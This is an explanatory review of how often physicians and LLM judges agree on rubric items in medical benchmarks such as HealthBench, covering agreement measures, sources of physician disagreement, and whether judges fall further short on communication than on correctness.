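# Do Expert Graders and Model Judges Agree More on Facts than on Style in Rubric Grading?

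## What does it mean for graders to agree on a rubric item?

Rubric grading scores answers that have no single correct wording, such as medical advice, legal essays or research plans. Someone who knows the subject writes a list of criteria, called rubric items. For each item, a grader marks whether the answer meets it or rates the answer on a scale, and the marks add up to a score. Researchers now widely use this method to evaluate language models. The graders are either expert graders, who have professional knowledge of the subject, or model judges, which are language models that mark the items in a person's place.

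Researchers adopted model judges because of the volume of grading. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese medical benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, with 2,500 cases and 30 rubric items per case. Scoring 11 models on it took 825,000 marks. No panel of physicians could grade every new model at that scale. Instead, researchers have experts mark a sample and compare the model judge's marks with theirs, which is called meta-evaluation.

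Experts also disagree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 marks that 186 physicians gave for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. The marks covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one rubric item applied to one answer and usually marked by two physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of these cases.

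Developers use these marks both to rank models and as rewards in training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), for example, the model writes an answer, a judge marks the items, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors on single items affect both uses. In that study, three model judges marked the same model's answers on a test of instruction following, each going through the whole checklist in one pass. The score was 55% with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 80% with GPT-4o. When the judges took the items one at a time and wrote out their reasons, the range narrowed to between 62% and 74%. If a judge's errors fall mostly on tone, the benchmark score is least reliable for tone, and the model learns least about tone from the reward.

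### One answer and four items

Suppose a man of 62 writes to a chatbot that his chest feels tight and he is sweating. The reply is to call 999 now, to sit down, and to take 300 mg of aspirin while he waits, unless he is allergic to it. The reply goes on: "Myocardial ischaemia often presents with diaphoresis." It ends there. The exchange is invented, but the advice follows that of the NHS, the British public health service. A short rubric for the reply could look like this:

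| Rubric item | Kind of item |
|---|---|
| Gives the aspirin dose as 300 mg, with the allergy exception | Factual |
| Urges emergency care without delay | Appropriateness |
| Uses plain language and explains technical terms | Stylistic |
| Shows empathy | Stylistic |

For a factual item, graders check whether the reply includes a particular fact, number or step and gets it right. For example, if the item is about a drug's dose, a grader can find the dose in the reply and look it up if they doubt the figure. When two graders disagree on a factual item, they can usually find out which of them made a mistake.

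Stylistic items concern how something is said, and graders can disagree about them in ways that rereading the reply will not settle. A strict grader marks the plain-language item as not met because "ischaemia" and "diaphoresis" are jargon. A more lenient grader marks it as met because everything the man must do is stated in everyday words. The reply also offers no words of comfort, but a grader might well argue that brief, clear orders are the considerate thing to give a frightened man.

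The referral item is harder to place. Anyone can see that the response says "call 999", just as anyone can see the dose, but the grader has to judge whether urging emergency care was right for this patient. Few physicians would object if the patient were a 62-year-old man with a tight chest and sweating. For a healthy 25-year-old with heartburn after a large meal, the same advice could be alarmist. The general criteria that Zheng and colleagues gave their physicians as a reference cover both concerns. One requires enough urgency in sending people to a doctor, and another warns against overreacting to minor symptoms. Items about hedging or asking the user for missing context also depend on the case. These are all appropriateness items, neither plain fact nor style. If a study sorts its items only into "objective" and "subjective", its result can depend on which group it puts them in.

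Some criteria are hard to classify even with careful sorting. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify HealthBench's criteria as factual, procedural or normative. One model classified 91% as normative, while another classified 71% that way.

### Two claims about style

The statement that graders agree less on style can mean two things. One is that experts agree less with one another on stylistic items than on factual ones. The other is that model judges fall further below the human level on stylistic items than on factual ones. The human level is the agreement that experts reach with one another on a given set of items, and a judge's shortfall is how far its agreement with experts falls below that level.

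Whether experts agree less on style than on facts is independent of whether a model judge falls further short of expert agreement on style, as two invented examples show. Suppose experts agree with one another at 0.80 on factual items and 0.60 on stylistic ones, and a judge agrees with them at 0.75 and 0.55. The experts agree less on style, but the judge's shortfall is 0.05 on both kinds of item. Now suppose the experts agree at 0.70 on both kinds, and the judge agrees with them at 0.68 on facts and 0.50 on style. The judge's shortfall is then 0.02 on facts and 0.20 on style, even though the experts agree equally on both.

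*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a result close to the case where only the experts have trouble. Three trained examiners and 26 model judges graded the same 15 Thai bar-exam essays. All 29 graders agreed well where the grading rules prescribed both parts of the mark. Where the rules left the quality of the reasoning to the examiner's judgement, the examiners split two to one between coherent readings, and 22 of the 26 models matched or came close to the majority reading. These items concern legal interpretation, which is nearer to appropriateness than to style, but they show that experts can divide on a kind of item while most model judges stay close to some of them. The study notes that choosing a judge for its agreement with such a panel builds in the majority's reading.

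Both effects appear together in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which compares five model judges with three human raters on questions about culture, using three rubrics on the same items. On task quality, the most checkable rubric, the average correlation between judge and human was 0.418, or 88% of the 0.474 correlation among the humans. On the two subjective rubrics, it fell to 0.207 and 0.239, or 58% and 66% of the human level. The humans agreed less with one another on those two rubrics, and the judges also fell further behind them.

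Many reports give only the judge's agreement with people, which depends both on how well the judge grades and on how much people agree with each other. In the co-scientist study, for example, people and model judges compared research plans on several criteria. Their raw agreement was 78–84% on whether a plan addressed the requirements and 50–66% on whether its execution was clear. Those percentages alone cannot show whether the judges were poor at assessing clarity or whether the human graders would also have disagreed with each other about it.

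### Measures of agreement

The table below shows how the common measures of agreement work, using invented decisions by an expert and a model judge who each marked the same 100 items.

| | Expert: met | Expert: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: met** | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| **Judge: not met** | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| **Total** | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two graders give the same mark, here (60 + 20) / 100 = 0.80. It is easy to interpret, but it overstates how well the graders' judgments match, because two graders who both favour one verdict will often agree by chance. HealthBench's physicians marked 77% of items as met, and two graders who marked items as met at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time.

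Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, gives the formula as kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict. In the table, the judge marks 72% of items as met and the expert marks 68%. By chance, they would both mark "met" on 0.72 × 0.68 = 0.490 of the items and both mark "not met" on 0.28 × 0.32 = 0.090, so Pe is 0.579. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.579) / (1 − 0.579), or about 0.52, which is roughly halfway between chance agreement (0) and perfect agreement (1). A negative kappa means that the graders agree less often than expected by chance.

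Macro F1 is another way to handle a lopsided table. It averages two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". The F1 score for a verdict is twice the number of items on which both graders gave it, divided by the total number of times the two graders gave it. For "met" that is 120 / (72 + 68) = 0.857, and for "not met" it is 40 / (28 + 32) = 0.667, so the average is about 0.76. The rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one, so a judge cannot get a high score by marking nearly everything as met. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark with rubric grading, uses macro F1 for this reason and notes that the result is the same whichever grader is the reference.

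The same set of marks gives 0.80, 0.52 or 0.76, depending on the measure. A kappa from one study therefore cannot be compared directly with a macro F1 from another, and a difference in agreement between kinds of item can come from the measure as well as from the graders.

For items with several levels, plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, so a 3 against a 4 is treated the same as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In the common quadratic form, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so on a five-level scale a one-level miss gets a sixteenth of the penalty for a four-level miss. The effect can be large. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a model judge exactly matched the level given by a panel of five experts on only 66.7% of the 135 examples, but the weighted kappa was 0.84 because all but two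 of the judge's scores were within one level of the panel's.

Correlation measures whether two graders' scores rise and fall together. James stresses that this is association, not agreement, since a grader who always scores one point lower than a colleague still correlates perfectly with that colleague. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports a roughly similar pattern. On one dimension, scored from 1 to 5, the judge averaged 3.50 and the experts 4.59, but their scores had a rank correlation of 0.70.

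### The human level as a reference

A judge's agreement with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how often experts agree with one another. If two physicians give the same mark on 75% of items, a judge that matches them on 72% agrees almost as often as a second physician would, and it would be wrong to call the other 28% errors. Borgohain and Mariathas cite HealthBench's finding that agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between physicians and between physicians and the model. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of 0.801, the average kappa between the study's human annotators.

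The level of human agreement is not necessarily an upper limit on a judge's performance. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of this supposed limit in language processing and found that prominent researchers had asserted it, but none had cited any evidence. They also found six papers describing 20 systems that had exceeded it.

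A judge can agree with two physicians more often than they agree with each other if the physicians make random slips. Suppose the physicians share the same standard, but each departs from it on one item in five through haste or inattention, independently of the other. They agree when both follow the standard or both slip, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A judge that always followed the standard would agree with each of them 80% of the time, because only one physician's slips would reduce that agreement. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) shows the same effect in a simulation. Two noisy annotators labelled 1,000 training examples between them, and a simple statistical model learned from the labels. On new examples, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, and the model agreed with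 them at about 0.35.

In a study by Zheng and colleagues, a small model trained on physicians' marks agreed with two independent groups of physicians more closely than the groups agreed with each other. The average macro F1 between the groups was 0.772, while the trained model scored 0.844 against one group and 0.808 against the other. GPT-5.1, without that training, scored 0.779 and 0.738. Matching the verdict physicians tend to give does not make the trained model a better clinician. If the physicians share a mistaken habit, a model trained on their marks can learn it.

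Averaging many experts' scores removes even more of their individual errors, so a judge compared with that average can more easily exceed the agreement between single experts. In the managerial study, single experts correlated with one another at only 0.158, while the judge correlated much more strongly with the mean of all 16. A fair measure of the judge's shortfall has to compare its agreement with single experts to their agreement with each other.

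Richie and colleagues also found that a model could still exceed the annotators' agreement with each other when the two annotators had somewhat different thresholds for a positive label, but it fell short when the annotators relied heavily on a feature of the examples that the model could not see. For a rubric item on empathy, that feature might be something in the tone of a reply that clinicians respond to and a model judge misses. The shortfall would then be real even if the clinicians were far from unanimous.

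## Do physicians agree more on some kinds of rubric item than on others?

In the HealthBench marks that Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed in February 2026, physicians disagreed somewhat more often on items worded as value judgements. But the kind of item barely helps predict which answers they will disagree on. Missing information in the user's message had a clearer effect on disagreement. Hardly any of the items require a plain fact, so we cannot tell from these marks alone whether physicians agree more on facts than on style.

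### What the physicians marked

HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, with rubrics written by 262 physicians from 60 countries. The rubrics contain more than 48,000 items, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public port of the benchmark. Physicians wrote most items for individual conversations, but 34 items, called the consensus criteria, recur across many conversations. According to *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (2026), each of these criteria was included in a rubric only when a majority of the reviewing physicians considered it relevant.

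Physicians can all consider a criterion relevant and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. In OpenAI's meta-evaluation, which covers only the 34 consensus criteria, physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. *RubricsTree* (2026), which uses these criteria to train a health assistant, nevertheless describes them as unambiguous and agreed upon across raters.

In 94.1% of cases, exactly two physicians gave a mark, and no case had marks from more than five. Raw agreement is about 77.5%. Since the physicians marked 77% of items as met, a judge that marked everything as met would agree with them about as often as they agree with each other. For this reason, *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, checks its judges separately on the items physicians marked as not met.

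The two published rates are enough for a rough estimate of the other measures. If every case had exactly two graders, both would have marked "met" in about 66% of cases and both "not met" in about 12%. Kappa would then be about 0.36 and macro F1 about 0.68. On the same assumption, a second physician would agree with a "met" mark about 85% of the time but with a "not met" mark only about half the time. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI Overviews, measured a macro F1 of 0.681 between physicians in a random sample of 3,000 of the marks, almost exactly the 0.68 estimated here.

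OpenAI uses its model GPT-4.1 as the judge for HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas cite HealthBench's result for GPT-4.1 as a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians, and *Does the Citation Matter?* reports 0.707 on its sample. On these criteria, GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with physicians slightly better than physicians agree with one another. HealthBench reports a range of 55 to 75% for both kinds of agreement. That range is close to the macro F1 between physicians, which Borgohain and Mariathas put at 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation. It is probably not raw agreement, which is higher than 75% over the whole set.

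They also suggest that GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 mostly reflects a cap imposed by the split cases, but that cap is a good deal higher. A judge that gave the physicians' shared verdict wherever they agreed would still contradict one physician in each split case, so it would match about 89% of all marks. Its macro F1 would be between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on how it decided the split cases. GPT-4.1 must therefore also contradict the physicians in many cases where they agreed with each other, even though it has reached the human level on these items.

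### How much depends on the criterion

To find out why marks differ, Borgohain and Mariathas coded each mark as 1 for met and 0 for not met, then fitted a linear mixed model. The model treats a mark as the sum of the overall average, an offset for the physician, an offset for the criterion, and whatever is left over. A lenient physician has a positive offset, and so does a criterion that most answers meet. The model estimates how widely the offsets vary.

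| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Remainder | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The typical offset, measured as the square root of the variance, is about 7 percentage points for physicians and about 17 for criteria. A fairly lenient physician, for example, marks items as met about 7 points more often than average. Differences in leniency therefore cause little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the marks of seven physicians with unusual marking patterns, the overall rate of disagreement changed by only 0.06 percentage points.

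The remainder includes differences between the cases themselves, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the case. They interpret the remainder as noise in the physicians' judgement, made up of individual reactions to particular cases and chance variation from one moment to the next. But suppose one answer asks the user about other medicines and another doesn't, and both physicians mark the criterion as met for the first and not met for the second. The physicians agree completely, yet the difference between the two answers ends up in the remainder.

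The 81.8% remainder combines physicians' disagreement over particular cases with real differences between answers, and the two can be roughly separated. If two physicians split on 22% of cases, their disagreement contributes half of that, or 0.11, to the variance of the marks. Subtracting the physicians' offsets leaves about 0.106, which is roughly 70% of the remainder and a little under 60% of all the variation. The rest of the remainder comes from differences between answers that the physicians agreed on. Disagreement over particular cases is still the largest source of variation, but it accounts for less than 81.8%.

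The missing term also weakens one of the study's negative findings. Borgohain and Mariathas added HealthBench's labels for the theme of the conversation and the "axis" of the criterion, such as accuracy or communication quality, to the model. The remainder shrank by just 0.12%. A much larger drop was hardly possible, because the labels are the same for both physicians who mark a case and so cannot explain why one says "met" and the other "not met".

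Their more direct test uses disagreement as the outcome. Each case counts as 1 if the physicians split and 0 if they were unanimous. The model estimates that 3.9% of the variation in splits lies between criteria. Two other ways of scoring disagreement, which account for the number of graders and the closeness of the split, both gave 3.6%. A logistic version of the model, which works on a different scale, gave 6.9%.

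Knowing the criterion can help much more in predicting the verdict than in predicting whether physicians disagree, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, if answers meet one criterion 85% of the time and another 55% of the time, but physicians split on 20% of cases under each, knowing the criterion helps predict the mark but not whether physicians will split.

Criteria account for 3.9% of the variation in whether physicians split on an individual case, which means that a criterion's rate of disagreement typically lies about 8 percentage points above or below the average of 22.7%. Physicians would split on about 14% of cases for a criterion one standard deviation below the average, and on about 31% for one equally far above it. Knowing the criterion therefore helps little in predicting a single split, but someone writing a rubric could still halve the rate of disagreement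 by choosing criteria well.

### Criteria worded as value judgements

The study's analysis of wording comes closest to comparing kinds of item. It uses labels that Borgohain and Mariathas had obtained by having Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro classify the criteria as factual, procedural or normative. The 34 criteria have 30 distinct wordings, which the study counts as 74 separate requirements. By majority vote, the models classified 70.3% of these requirements as normative, meaning that they call for a value judgement.

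Physicians disagreed more on criteria with a higher share of normative language (p = 0.005). In the regression, the expected rate of disagreement rises from roughly 19% when that share is one standard deviation below average to 26% when it is one standard deviation above. Criterion length and answer length had no clear effect. Together, the three features accounted for only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement.

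That figure is less damning than it looks. Wording is part of the criterion, so it can't explain more of the disagreement than the 3.6% to 6.9% that the criterion as a whole explains. The measures are not strictly comparable, but wording may well account for a fair part of the criterion's small share.

The physicians gave thousands of marks, but the comparison of wordings is limited by having only 34 criteria. Across those criteria, the correlation between normative wording and the rate of disagreement was 0.31, which is not significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.073). A regression across the criteria accounted for 19% of the differences between them (p = 0.036). The regression across cases (p = 0.005) corrects for the fact that cases under the same criterion are not independent, but this correction tends to give p-values that are too low when there are so few criteria. The results all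 point the same way, but a handful of different criteria could change them.

The sorting is also not very reliable, since the three models agreed with one another at a kappa of only about 0.43, despite a raw agreement of 80%. If their mistakes were random, the true link between wording and disagreement is probably stronger than the measured one. But if they tended to call a criterion normative because it looked hard to judge, the result is partly circular.

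Even if every item were sorted correctly, the normative class would not isolate style, because it includes items about appropriateness as well as style. The finding supports the modest claim that physicians agree somewhat less on criteria that require evaluation than on criteria that require checking.

### Differences between themes

HealthBench's conversations fall into seven themes. The rate of disagreement is highest for context seeking (asking for needed information), at 30.0%, followed by emergency referrals at 25.8%. It is lowest for hedging (showing the right amount of caution when something is uncertain), at 19.2%.

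All three are about appropriateness, so appropriateness items lie at both ends of the range. The theme closest to style is fitting an answer to the user's level of expertise. If the seven groups in the reanalysis match the benchmark's themes, as their names suggest, the rate for that theme must lie between 19.2% and 25.8%. Physicians would then disagree no more about whether an answer suits its reader than about whether it correctly tells someone to go to hospital. That does not fit the idea that style is uniquely hard to agree on, although a theme is only a rough guide to what its criteria cover.

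Physicians can disagree even about a criterion that looks checkable, as the emergency conversations show. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) sorted the 482 conversations in this theme by the physicians' majority view. There were 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies, and 180 conditional cases, where the right advice depended on facts the user had not given. The remaining 29 had no single majority category. For conditional cases, the criterion requires the answer to ask about the missing risk factors before deciding. An appendix to the benchmark also accepts an answer that says when the user should seek emergency care.

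A reply might tell a user with stomach pain to go to hospital if a fever develops or the pain moves to the lower right side. It would fail under the strict wording because it includes no question, but pass under the permissive wording. Two physicians could read it equally carefully, agree about the medicine, and still give it different marks.

The ranking of themes is also tentative because it uses raw rates of splits, which depend on how often answers meet the criteria. In the earlier example, both criteria had a 20% rate of splits, but kappa would be about 0.22 for the criterion that answers meet 85% of the time and 0.60 for the one they meet 55% of the time. Hedging's low rate could be due to easy criteria that nearly every answer meets, and correcting for chance might then move it down the ranking.

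### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The clearest pattern in the reanalysis has more to do with the conversation than with the criterion. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged 711 of the conversations by what was uncertain in them. Borgohain and Mariathas matched these tags to 8,526 cases and compared the rates of disagreement.

| What is uncertain in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
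|---|---|---|
| Information is missing or the wording is ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |
| Only the medicine itself is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Nothing | 2,730 | 13.2% |

Physicians had 2.55 times the odds of disagreeing when information was missing (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). Real medical ambiguity had no detectable effect, with an odds ratio of 1.01 (interval 0.82 to 1.25), so any effect is likely small.

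Physicians do not disagree more where medicine itself has no firm answer. They are grading a response, which they can do even when the medical question is unsettled. If a user asks whether a supplement helps with migraine and the trials conflict, two physicians who know this can both check whether the response admits it. But suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child and mentions neither age nor weight. One physician accepts a dosing table that covers every weight, while the other wants the response to ask how much the child weighs. They agree on the pharmacology but disagree about what a good response does when a detail is missing.

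The three groups in the table have a combined rate of 19.2%, the same as the rate for hedging, so these tags probably cover only that theme. A different set of tags, covering another 3,230 cases, recorded whether a conversation gave enough context for a good answer. Physicians split on 35.3% of the cases with too little context and 25.8% of those with enough. Disagreement was again higher when information was missing, but even with enough context, physicians split about twice as often as they did on the cases in the table where nothing was uncertain. Something other than missing information must also be dividing them, and the criteria themselves are an obvious candidate.

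Borgohain and Mariathas call this a cleaner causal test than their others because physicians assigned the tags independently of the marks. But it still compares different conversations. As they describe it, the regression has no term for the criterion, and conversations with missing information may also be marked more often under the criteria that are hardest to judge. A stronger test would be to take one conversation, add the missing detail to a copy, and have physicians mark answers to both versions under the same criterion.

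They advise closing the information gaps in test conversations. That makes sense for many purposes, but not when a benchmark is meant to test whether a model notices missing information. Giving the child's weight would remove the disagreement, but the item would no longer test whether the model notices that the weight is missing. A narrower item may work better in such cases. Two physicians have less to disagree about when the item is "asks for the child's weight before giving a dose" than when it is "seeks context where needed".

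Even this pattern accounts for only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and the other features Borgohain and Mariathas tried were no more useful for predicting splits in advance. No two medical specialties differed significantly after they corrected for the 300 pairwise comparisons. Physicians grading within their apparent specialty agreed no better, although Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person received. Simple features of the text separated split cases from unanimous ones only slightly better than chance, and numerical representations of the full text did no better than chance.

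Physicians agreed on clearly good answers and divided over borderline ones. They split on 1.9% of cases where nearly all the marks were "met", compared with 38.5% where fewer than half were. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because a split verdict also pulls the average towards the middle. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed most of that overlap, answer quality accounted for about 3% of the variation.

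No physician marked the same case twice, so we don't know how much of the disagreement reflects lasting differences of opinion. Some physicians might well contradict their own earlier marks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If such inconsistency causes most of the splits, adding graders per case would average it out, but if physicians hold different standards, adding graders would only measure their disagreement more precisely. With two graders, nearly every split is a tie. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a later test of model judges on HealthBench items, excluded tied cases, and with them most of the cases that physicians find hard.

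### Items written for a single case

The rubrics as a whole look quite different from the 34 shared criteria. By Inspect Evals' count, 39% of all items concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication quality and 4% following instructions. Physicians wrote thousands of items that name a particular drug, threshold or warning sign, but the meta-evaluation included these only if they were among the 34. The reanalysis therefore mainly compares appropriateness items with one another.

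Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing evidence in *JHealthBench-L*. They adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics to Japanese medicine and had two physicians mark each item on one answer per conversation. Nearly three quarters of the items concern accuracy or completeness, and 7% concern communication. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 items that both saw in the same wording. How this agreement compares with HealthBench's depends heavily on the measure. The kappa and macro F1 in the HealthBench column are estimated from its published rates.

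| | HealthBench, 34 shared criteria | *JHealthBench-L*, mostly case-specific items |
|---|---|---|
| Items marked as met | 77% | 48% |
| Raw agreement | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | about 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Macro F1 | about 0.68 | 0.756 |

Raw agreement is slightly lower on the case-specific items, but chance-corrected agreement is clearly higher, because the Japanese physicians marked "met" and "not met" about equally often and so were much less likely to agree by chance. We would expect this if physicians agree more on concrete medical content than on appropriateness.

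Other differences between the two studies could produce the same result, since the physicians, language and answers all changed. The Japanese physicians also reviewed each item's wording in the same session as they marked the answers, so they had thought about what it meant. The gap narrows on 52 conversations that appear in both sets, where the original HealthBench physicians had a macro F1 of 0.728 with one another. Hisada and colleagues do not report agreement separately for accuracy and communication items, which would be the most helpful comparison.

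Their review is further evidence that physicians who approve an item may still disagree when they grade with it. Both physicians accepted 93.6% of the items without changes, yet they gave different marks on about a quarter of them.

Some case-specific items also involve judgment rather than plain fact. One original HealthBench rubric concerns a breastfeeding mother who takes the antidepressant sertraline and feels groggy. It awards 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose and deducts 10 for recommending this without first consulting her psychiatrist. Hisada and colleagues trace the contradiction to the merging of rubrics from several physicians, who disagreed about what good advice was before anyone had graded an answer.

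For some items that look factual, the right answer depends on the country. For a conversation about chest pain, the direct translation of the original rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalised replies that left out aspirin. One reply, which told the user to call Japan's emergency number and avoid driving, scored 0.51 under that rubric and 0.84 under the version that Japanese physicians had revised.

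HealthBench's accuracy label also mixes factual items with items about appropriateness. *Does the Citation Matter?* defines accuracy as covering both medically correct content and hedging when the evidence is uncertain. How narrow an item is may affect agreement as much as whether it is factual. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), raters were more consistent on items written for a specific case than on several broad ratings of the whole consultation, and the case-specific items included communication and counselling.

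## Do model judges match clinicians better on correctness than on communication?

In the clearest clinical comparison, a study of a chatbot for pregnant women in India, the model judge agreed with clinicians more on correctness than on communication, but the clinicians also agreed with one another more on correctness. The judge and the clinicians used different definitions of communication, so it remains uncertain how well a judge can assess it. Other clinical studies found nearly equal agreement across their categories, but those categories barely cover style.

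### The maternal-health study

*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for users who write in English, Hindi or Assamese, many of whom have limited health literacy. The full system looks up passages in vetted guidelines, and GPT-4-Turbo uses them to write an answer. The judge, Gemini Pro, scored answers to 781 real questions on up to 14 criteria, from 1 (best) to 3.

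Three medical professionals with experience in maternal health scored 59 answers. All three scored 18, two scored another 25, and one scored the remaining 16. The sample leaves out the fixed texts that the system sends in emergencies, so it hardly tests whether the judge and the experts agree about urging emergency care.

The comparison covers correctness, communication quality and localization (how well an answer suits the local language and culture). The table reports quadratic weighted kappa.

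| | Correctness | Communication | Localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa between experts, average | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Kappa between experts, range over three pairs | 0.34 to 0.70 | −0.04 to 0.19 | 0.09 to 0.60 |
| Kappa between judge and experts | 0.31 | 0.045 | 0.34 |
| Expert within half a point of the other experts | 78% | 72% | 75% |
| Judge within half a point of the experts | 81% | 74% | 87% |

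Every pair of experts agreed more on correctness than any pair did on communication. That is reasonable evidence that these three experts differed more about communication, but the pairs had only 39, 22 and 18 answers in common. The average of 0.45 is weighted by those numbers, so the highest value, 0.70, must come from one of the two pairs with fewer shared answers. Otherwise the average would be above 0.5. For localization, one pair shared just eight answers, which is too few for a meaningful kappa.

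The judge's shortfall is largest on correctness, at 0.14, compared with 0.10 on communication and 0.03 on localization. As a share of the human level, though, the judge did worst on communication, where it reached only 32%, compared with 69% on correctness and 92% on localization. The two measures differ because the experts agreed so little on communication. Even if the judge had scored communication at random, with a kappa of about zero, its shortfall would have been only 0.14, the same as its shortfall on correctness.

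These figures are imprecise because a kappa calculated from 59 answers has a margin of error of about ±0.25. Even the gap between 0.31 and 0.045 could be due to chance. The judge also had a slight advantage because Jha and colleagues compared its scores with the experts' average score for each answer, but compared the experts with one another in pairs.

### Two definitions of communication

The low kappa for communication may also be due to the judge and the experts using different versions of the criteria, which Jha and colleagues revised twice during the project. To compare the scores, Jha and colleagues matched each expert dimension with the judge's nearest criterion or the average of two.

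| Dimension | What the experts scored | What the judge scored |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the medical statements are correct | Correctness |
| Communication | Readability, no unexplained jargon, logical flow, conciseness | Average of completeness and tone |
| Localization | Accurate translation, culturally appropriate tone and assumptions | Average of language match and cultural appropriateness |

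The experts and the model judge scored much the same thing for correctness, but not for communication. The experts' correctness scale had four levels and had to be converted to three. The judge had a separate criterion for clear, simple language, which seems closer to what the experts scored as communication, but the comparison leaves it out.

Completeness can conflict with conciseness. Over the 781 questions, the judge gave its highest completeness scores to the simplest version of the chatbot, which had no retrieval. Jha and colleagues think this is because that version wrote smoother, more expansive answers. An expert grading for conciseness might well mark those answers down.

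The tone criterion probably did little to offset this. For the two versions with retrieval, the judge's average tone scores were 1.03 and 1.07, so nearly every answer got the best score and tone did little to separate good answers from bad ones. If tone scores were similar for the 59 answers, the judge's "communication" score mostly reflected completeness. The kappa of 0.045 would then mainly show that the judge's completeness scores did not predict the experts' readability ratings.

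The experts' kappa of 0.14 does not have this problem, since all three used the same definition. Jha and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the subjectivity of tone, clarity and alarmism, and say that the judge shows the same pattern. Their explanation is plausible, but to compare the judge with the experts, we would need a fairer test in which both score the same criterion.

The correctness dimension isn't purely factual either. The experts judged only two of the 59 answers to have a serious correctness problem, and both responded to questions that lacked important details. One answer treated slow fetal growth as possibly normal without stressing the need for an examination. The other assumed a stage of pregnancy that the user had not mentioned and reassured her on that basis. Both failures concern how to answer with incomplete information, so they resemble the appropriateness items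 on which HealthBench's physicians disagreed.

### Close scores with low kappa

The judge looks much better when agreement is measured by how far apart the scores are. On communication, it was within half a point of the experts' average for 74% of answers, slightly more often than an expert was within half a point of the others. It also matched or slightly exceeded the experts on the other two dimensions. The average distance between scores was similar too, at 0.40 points for the judge and 0.41 for the experts on communication, and 0.29 and 0.27 on correctness.

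Unlike kappa, these figures are not corrected for chance agreement, which matters when most scores are alike. The experts' average score for correctness was 1.32, so most of their scores must have been near the good end of the scale.

Averaging two criteria also makes it easier for the judge's score to be close to the experts'. If the judge gives an answer a 1 for tone and a 2 for completeness, the communication score is 1.5, which is within half a point of any expert average from 1 to 2. The judge's single score for correctness has no such middle value, so the 74% and 81% are not quite comparable.

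Jha and colleagues use the judge mainly to compare versions of the chatbot and leave the final assessment of safety to clinicians. Averaging over 781 questions removes much of the judge's random error, but not a consistent preference for longer, more complete answers, which could still favour one version over another.

### Giving the judge the evidence

The judge's agreement with the experts on correctness depended on the reference material it had for checking answers. An early version agreed with them only 68.3% of the time. It marked answers down for admitting uncertainty and rewarded fluent but unsupported claims. It also treated advice from Indian guidelines as wrong.

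Jha and colleagues then gave the judges the guideline passages that the chatbot had retrieved and told them to assess whether those passages supported each claim, instead of relying on their own knowledge. For example, a local guideline may recommend a different dose of a supplement from the one in most of a judge's training data. The judge might mark the local dose as an error unless it can check the answer against the guideline.

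Jha and colleagues report that this brought the judge substantially closer to what the experts wanted, but they give no percentage for the revised version. They also changed the evidence and the instructions together, so we don't know how much each contributed.

The method has limits even for factual items. Only answers written with retrieval come with passages, and some of the 59 answers in the expert comparison were written without it. The kappa of 0.31 for correctness therefore covers both answers the judge could check against evidence and answers it could not. The passages were also often incomplete. The judge's average score for whether they contained the necessary information was 1.89 for the full system and 2.48 for the version without emergency triage. If a guideline is out of date, a judge that only checks for support will also accept the outdated advice.

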